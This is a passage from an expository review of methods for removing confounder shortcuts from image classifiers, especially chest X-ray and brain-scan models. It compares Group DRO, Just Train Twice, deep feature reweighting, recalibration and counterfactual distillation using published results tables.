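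In *Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation*, Hwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether making the final prediction independent of the confounder is enough. They calculated that a classifier could reach 94% accuracy on their artificial images using both the signal and the confounder, but only 83% using the signal alone. Enforcing independence on the prediction gave 87%, so the classifier was still using some of the confounder. Enforcing it on the features gave 84%, and the squared distance correlation with the confounder fell from 0.30 to 0.06.

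On the same collection of faces, their method scored 96.6%, compared with 94.8% for BR-Net and 93.0% for the same architecture without the constraint. Its features were also less related to skin shade than BR-Net's. Yet its accuracy for people with the darkest skin, whom the correction was meant to help, was 87.3%, lower than the unconstrained network's 90.1%.

### Splitting the features in two

In disentanglement, the extractor produces two sets of features, one to predict the label and the other to predict the confounder, and training penalises any dependence between them. Müller and Berens compared three such penalties with oversampling and adversarial training. Besides effusion with sex as the confounder, they used handwritten digits with stroke thickness as the confounder, and retinal scans in which the task was to find drusen (small deposits under the retina) and the confounder was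 an artificial filter.

The table shows the AUC on test images where the link, present in 95% of training cases, was reversed. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict sex from the features meant for effusion. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Digits | Effusion | Drusen | Sex readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Oversampling | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
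| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and oversampling | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |

For effusion, plain oversampling worked as well as any of the more elaborate methods. Sex was still fairly easy to predict from the model's features, but a model can encode sex without relying on it, and the AUC barely dropped. Oversampling was less dependable on the retinal scans. Its results varied widely between training runs, and combining it with distance correlation worked clearly better.

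Among the methods that didn't use oversampling, the mutual-information penalty worked best, but it was slow. It trains another network to estimate how much the two lists have in common. It took 52 minutes on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with oversampling, and more than eight hours on the digits.

Müller and Berens suggest that maximum mean discrepancy did poorly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. As they applied it, the penalty compares the distributions of the two lists, so it would be at its minimum if the lists were identical, even though each would then completely determine the other. This may be a simpler explanation for the poor result.

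Each list had only two features, far fewer than most medical classifiers use, and each experiment had one known confounder. A network prevented from using one shortcut may use another. The COVID-19 datasets contained several shortcuts, including corner markers and shoulder position, so an adversary trained on the markers alone could have left most of the problem in place.

### Weakening the link without removing it

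In *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) leave age in the features and correct the pattern of errors it causes. After one pass through the training data, they measured how far each prediction was from the label. Older people had smaller errors if they had the disease and larger errors if they didn't, which is the pattern a classifier would produce if it treated age as a sign of disease.

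They fitted a line to the errors by age, separately for each label, and added the squared slopes to the loss:

$$\text{label loss} + \lambda\left(C_0\,\beta_0^2 + C_1\,\beta_1^2\right)$$

Here β<sub>0</sub> is the slope among people without the disease and β<sub>1</sub> is the slope among those with it. The factors C shrink the penalty when a training batch contains too narrow a range of ages to estimate a slope. Cases far from the overall trend also get less weight, so a few unusual patients don't dominate.

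Kurian and colleagues tested this on effusion in CheXpert and an enlarged heart in MIMIC-CXR, including versions with younger training patients and older test patients. They measured how much the odds of a positive prediction changed per decade of age among people with the same label. On average, the method reduced this change from 32% to 21% for an enlarged heart and from 18% to 8% for effusion, while AUC fell by less than half a percentage point. Adversarial training did nearly as well on the heart task when training and test ages were similar, at 22%, but under the largest age shift the change was 32%, no better than with ordinary training. Balancing the ages within each batch did worse than ordinary training, at 38%.

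The comparison favours the new method because its penalty and the fairness measure both describe how errors change with age within a label. A straight-line fit would also miss poor performance on both the youngest and the oldest patients. But the result is consistent with the problem with requiring independence from age across all patients, which is what an adversary is trained for when diagnosis is ignored. A change in disease rates can undo that independence.

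Wang and colleagues used a cruder method, distorting the training images, which needs no record of the confounder. They rotated the images up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them and applied a fisheye effect. On chest X-rays, the AUC for recognising race fell from about 0.95 to between 0.71 and 0.83, and age also became harder to recognise. The AUC for sex barely changed, from 0.992 to 0.986. The average AUC for the radiological findings fell from 0.744 to 0.724.

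Gaps in error rates shrank by about 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. The largest improvement in relative terms was for sex, which the distortion had hardly hidden, so hiding demographics can't be the whole explanation. The gap between the sexes was also small to begin with, and its fall from 0.027 to 0.021 was smaller than the uncertainty. Distortion takes little compute and can even be applied to test images without retraining, but these results are weak evidence that it removes shortcuts.

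### What disappears with the confounder

Age can affect a diagnosis through the body as well as through the way the data were collected. If ageing changes the brain in ways that raise the risk of disease, those changes are part of what a scan can legitimately reveal. Pfeuffer and colleagues call this the mediated part of the image's effect. They proved that any prediction uncorrelated with every function of age must lose this part, whether the developer used regression or an adversary. Linear erasure loses it too, and can still leave enough information for a more flexible network to recover age.

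Removing information that a confounder can predict is a loss for some purposes but not others. Chyzhyk and colleagues note that researchers may want to know whether a brain scan helps to diagnose Alzheimer's disease beyond what they can already predict from age. For that purpose, removing everything that age can predict is reasonable. A doctor who wants the most accurate diagnosis has no reason to discard that information, as long as the link with age is the same in the clinic as in the training data.

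*Causal-Adversarial Probing of Clinical Covariates for Prostate MRI Grading* (2026) uses adversarial training to investigate whether a clinical variable is a shortcut, a proxy for the disease or irrelevant. It suppresses one variable at a time in the features of a network that grades prostate tumours, and compares the result with the original network. If nothing changes, the variable was probably irrelevant or redundant. A drop in accuracy could mean either a shortcut or a proxy, as in Sharma's erasure test on all patients, unless the developer measures it on a balanced test set, where losing a shortcut should not reduce accuracy.

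Pfeuffer and colleagues propose including the confounder, here age, in the model instead of removing it. They train a network as usual, then refit its last layer with age as an additional input, using people who were not in its training data. The age term can then account for age's separate effect, so the image features don't have to. To make a prediction, they average over the ages in the training data. This gives every patient the same contribution from age but keeps any real effect of ageing that shows in the scan.

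They tested this on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, with heavy drinking as the label. They resampled the training data so that drinking was strongly linked to both sex and age, and treated sex as the signal and age as the confounder. On a test set where age did not predict drinking, an ordinary network's AUC was about 0.70 after training on age-balanced data and 0.62 after training on confounded data. Refitting with age recovered most of the difference, while regressing or erasing age after training recovered little. Sex is much easier to see in a brain scan than most diseases are, so a subtle disease might be harder to separate from age.

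The approach also has trouble when the image fully reveals the confounder, as with a corner marker on an X-ray. The model then cannot separate the marker's contribution to the prediction from that of the rest of the image. An adversary is better suited to that case because the marker contains no useful information about the patient's lungs.

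## Retraining for the worst-served groups and recalibrating scores

A developer can also leave the confounder in the features and correct the errors it causes. Some methods give rare groups more influence in training, so that a rule that fails on them no longer has a low loss. Recalibration leaves the network as it is and adjusts its scores. The methods differ in what the developer has to know about the confounder:

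| Method | Confounder labels needed |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | Every training and validation image |
| Just Train Twice | A small validation set |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | A small balanced set |
| Recalibration | A validation set and every new patient |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | None, but an expert has to judge generated images |

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss of ordinary training with the loss of the group where the network does worst:

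$$\min_f \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

In a training set with the same makeup as the invented brain scans, the loss on the 20 healthy older people gets 2% of the weight in the average. Under Group DRO, it gets all the weight whenever it is the highest of any group's. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues used a gradual version that gives every group a weight. After each batch, it raises the weights of groups with a high loss and updates the network on the weighted sum of the group losses. The finished network can classify an image without a group label.

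With default settings, Group DRO did nothing for hair colour in CelebA. Accuracy in the worst group was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. A large network can memorise its training images, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, and then the worst group's loss is as low as the average. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to prevent memorisation, either with a penalty on large weights that was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength or by stopping training early. These are the worst-group accuracies on test images:

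| | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same restrictions made ordinary training worse. A network that can't memorise the exceptions has to get some cases wrong, and with ordinary training these are the rare ones. With early stopping, Group DRO reduced average accuracy by less than three points.

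Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the smallest group lost 15.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues accounted for this by adding C/√n<sub>g</sub> to each group's loss, where n<sub>g</sub> is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. The added term is about seven times as large for the 1,387 blond men in CelebA as for the 71,629 non-blond women.

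### Learning from a first network's mistakes

Recording the confounder for every training image can be expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a first network's mistakes to guess which cases conflict:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a short time.
2. List the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on the same data, with each listed image repeated many times.

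A network that learns the shortcut early at first misclassifies mostly conflicting cases. If the first stage runs too long, the network memorises those cases too, and the list of errors may end up empty. Nam and colleagues had already used a similar idea but trained the two networks side by side.

Across two image and two text datasets, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2. The gain in worst-group accuracy closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. The developer still has to choose how long to train the first network and how often to repeat its mistakes, and Liu and colleagues found that group labels on the validation images were essential for these choices. The list of mistakes can also contain mislabelled images, and repeating those would train the second network to give wrong answers.

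### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, assumes that an ordinary network has learned the true signal but gives the confounder too much weight in its last layer. The developer freezes the rest of the network and retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group, preferably images the network has not seen. According to Delzer and Bender, a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data gave results similar to Group DRO's in the original experiments.

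Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, reran all three methods with the same kind of network:

| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 98.0% | 44.8% | 95.6% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 96.5% | 87.6% | 92.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 95.8% | 49.8% | 88.9% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 93.8% | 89.9% | 91.1% |

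The method that needed the least computation did best in the worst group on both datasets. Just Train Twice barely improved on ordinary training for CelebA. However, Alavi did not tune any of these methods, and shortened the first stage on Waterbirds to save computing time. The published Waterbirds figure for Just Train Twice is 86.7%, so its results evidently depend a good deal on tuning.

DFR can't help if the features lack the true signal. Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in photographs with four added shortcuts, such as a coloured border, each of which matched the label in 95% of cases. Alavi also made new versions of the images in which the shortcuts no longer predicted the label. Retraining the whole network on such images gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, while retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%. The networks in the table had already learned general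 visual features from ImageNet, which probably helped DFR.

Success on these datasets is also weak evidence of success on data from other sources. The chest X-ray models that Yang and colleagues corrected did not reliably stay fair at new hospitals.

### Rescaling scores to a common disease rate

Because ordinary training fits scores to each group's own disease rate, Kina and Petersen rescale every group to one common rate. If r is a patient's score, π<sub>g</sub> the disease rate in the patient's group and π* the common rate, the odds for the new score r′ are

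$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

In the earlier example, 75% of the older people and 25% of the younger ones had the disease, so age agreed with the diagnosis in 75% of cases. A patient with the disease sign scored 0.92 if older and 0.57 if younger. If the common rate is 50%, the formula divides the older patient's odds of disease by 3, from 12 to 4, and multiplies the younger patient's odds by 3, from 1.33 to 4. Odds of 4 are a probability of 0.80, so both patients now get the same score, which is correct for a population in which age doesn't predict the disease. A different common rate would change the scores but not the ranking of patients.

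A real network's scores rarely match the disease rates this neatly. Kina and Petersen therefore fitted a separate correction curve for patients with and without a chest drain, using validation images weighted so that sick and healthy patients counted equally. They tested this on the networks trained with the link between drains and pneumothorax:

| Network | Aligned cases, before and after | Conflicting cases, before and after |
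|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, fully trained | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen foundation model | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen foundation model | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.89 |

Recalibration doesn't change a network's features or weights, so the ordinary network must already have had some evidence about the diagnosis besides the drain. If its scores had reflected only drains, the AUCs for aligned and conflicting cases would have added up to 1 under any such rescaling, because any gain on one set would have meant an equal loss on the other, but they added up to 1.46. The extra evidence may not all have come from the collapsed lung, since the researchers balanced only drains and another clue could have helped. Kina and Petersen conclude that the main fault lies in the final classification layers, which is also the assumption behind DFR. In their test,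 though, DFR reached AUCs of only 0.81 on aligned cases and 0.45 on conflicting ones.

After the correction, the foundation models performed better on conflicting cases than on aligned ones. Either the correction was too strong, or an untreated collapsed lung is easier to see than one that a drain has partly re-expanded.

If each correction curve always rises with the score, recalibration also keeps the patients within each group in the same order. It can stop a healthy patient with a drain from ranking above a sick patient without one, but the network gets no better at telling sick from healthy among patients without a drain, for whom a missed pneumothorax is most dangerous.

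In practice, choosing the right curve requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen also offer a training penalty that avoids this requirement by pushing the two groups' average scores together among patients with the same diagnosis. With MedImageInsight, the penalty reached 0.77 on aligned cases and 0.89 on conflicting cases.

The evidence is also limited. The test set had 100 images, 25 from each group, so an AUC of 0.73 is uncertain by about plus or minus 0.14. Another network produced the drain labels. It had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images, but the researchers kept only its most confident predictions. On a second collection, SIIM-ACR, also with a 100-image test set, the network with ordinary training scored 0.99 on aligned cases and 0.50 on conflicting ones, and recalibrating it again gave the best result.

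The same target rate for every group is not always right, since some links between group and label also hold where the classifier will be used. The formula works just as well with a separate target for each group, so a hospital that knows its own disease rate in each group could use those rates.

### Correcting a network with eight conflicting cases

Group DRO and DFR became known for their results on datasets with more conflicting cases than many medical projects have. Delzer and Bender tested them under harsher conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the confounder matched the label in 98% of cases in one or both classes. Each conflicting group had eight training images and two validation images.

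Two of the five methods compared, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, use labelled images to find the confounder's direction in the network's features. P-ClArC moves every image's features to the same position along that direction, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new conflicting cases:

1. Generate versions of each image that flip the classifier's answer.
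2. Ask an expert whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, add the generated image to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set.

Suppose a smile classifier relies on a watermark that is bolder on smiling faces. Making the watermark bolder on a serious face may change the classifier's answer to "smiling". The expert sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the edited picture is added to the training data as a serious face with a bold watermark, the kind of example that was missing.

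The nine test datasets came from five sources: artificial squares, smiles with a watermark, blond hair with gender, tissue slides from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles, whose size was linked to their maturity. Averaged over all nine, with correct group labels for the methods that need them, the results were:

| Method | Average of the group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy | Datasets where it did best |
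|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | 0 |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 0 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 2 |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 6 |

The last column shows the number of wins by average group accuracy, Delzer and Bender's main measure. CFKD leads RR-ClArC by only about three points in worst-group accuracy.

Sidney Bender also devised CFKD, with other colleagues, and Delzer co-authored a later paper on it. Some of the conditions also favoured CFKD. A network trained on balanced data replaced the human expert, so CFKD benefited indirectly from data that the other methods never had. DFR had to reuse training images, usually only 32, and in most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly and had almost nothing to learn from them. On the follicles, where DFR had 372 images, it raised the average group accuracy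 from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. Group DRO started from an already trained network instead of training one from scratch, which probably lowered its accuracy too.

CFKD also failed completely on one version of the tissue slides, where it left the average at 75.4%, while DFR reached 81.8%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because judging whether a generated tissue image is realistic requires a pathologist.

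### Unreliable labels and unreliable tuning

A hospital that has just discovered a confounder often has no group labels, so Delzer and Bender also tried to produce them automatically with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. SpRAy worked almost perfectly on the squares, where the confounder was background brightness. On one version of the watermarked faces, it assigned 30 images to a group that had 10 members, and only six of the 30 belonged there. It produced no usable labels for gender in the hair-colour task.

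SpRAy sorts images by whatever most distinguishes their heatmaps, which may not be the confounder the developer has in mind. It grouped the celebrity photographs by background colour, and some of the tissue slides by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. Standard clustering algorithms rarely found the right groups, even when they were visible in a plot, so the researchers had to outline most of them by hand, knowing what to look for in a way that a developer with a new dataset would not.

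Even with correct labels, it is hard to choose settings when a conflicting group has few validation images. With two images, measured accuracy for the group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right on 30% of such cases will get both images right 9% of the time, so a search through dozens of settings may well find one that looks perfect by luck. When Delzer and Bender applied P-ClArC to one version of the hair-colour task, correcting the network at its first layer gave the best validation results, but correcting it at the sixth would have given better test results. The problem was worst for methods with many settings. Group DRO and DFR have few, so there were fewer chances to pick a bad network by accident.

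CFKD avoids group labels in tuning by measuring the share of generated images that the expert agrees have changed class. This share should rise towards 100% as the classifier stops relying on the confounder. However, a generator that never alters the confounder would make a biased classifier look unbiased.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

All of these tests except the cats and dogs had a single known confounder. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of the training images, and both conflict with it in only 0.25%.

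The researchers trained Group DRO with labels for one confounder or for both. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy it lost on each kind of conflicting case, compared with its accuracy on data like the training set:

| Confounder labels used | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
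| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for the background more than doubled the loss when the object conflicted, and correcting for the object doubled the loss when the background conflicted. The pattern was the same but weaker with DFR.

Just Train Twice needs no confounder labels in training, but it ran into the same problem because networks learn the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, each figure was about 71%. A first network that stops after one pass therefore mostly identifies the images with a conflicting background. In tests by Li and colleagues, stopping after one pass reduced the loss from backgrounds but increased the loss from objects, while stopping after two passes did the opposite.

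Alavi repeated the test in November 2026. Just Train Twice cut the accuracy lost to conflicting backgrounds from 8.3 to 1.2 points but raised the accuracy lost to conflicting objects from 10.1 to 16.4 points. The loss from conflicting objects varied by about five points across three training runs, so the increase is not certain. Waterbirds pictures with a watermark as a second confounder gave a clearer result. Randomising the backgrounds in training lowered accuracy on birds with only a conflicting watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and randomising the watermarks lowered accuracy on birds with only a conflicting background from 91.9% to 86.2%.

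Alavi explains this with a linear model that adds the contributions of the true signal and the shortcuts. Suppose the signal has a strength of 2, the background 4 and the object 3. If only the object conflicts with the correct class, the total for that class is 2 + 4 − 3 = 3, and the classifier is right. Once training removes the background's contribution, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the classifier is wrong because the background no longer offsets the object. If both shortcuts conflict with the correct class, removing the background's contribution raises the total from −5 to −1.

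In this model, removing a shortcut can harm particular groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy. On the watermarked birds, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when Alavi randomised only the backgrounds, and to 98.2% with both backgrounds and watermarks randomised. A developer who tracked only worst-group accuracy would miss the groups that the correction had harmed. In the COVID-19 datasets, removing the corner markers might have helped overall while causing new errors in patients whose shoulder position conflicted with their diagnosis.

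The model also implies that a developer doesn't have to remove every shortcut, because the classifier will be right in every group once the signal is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined. The developer still has to find the strong shortcuts and change them in the images without changing the class. With exact replacements for the backgrounds and objects in UrbanCars, Alavi's method reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%. When a generative model made the changes, worst-group accuracy was 72.0%, largely because many of the edited images still showed the original kind of background.
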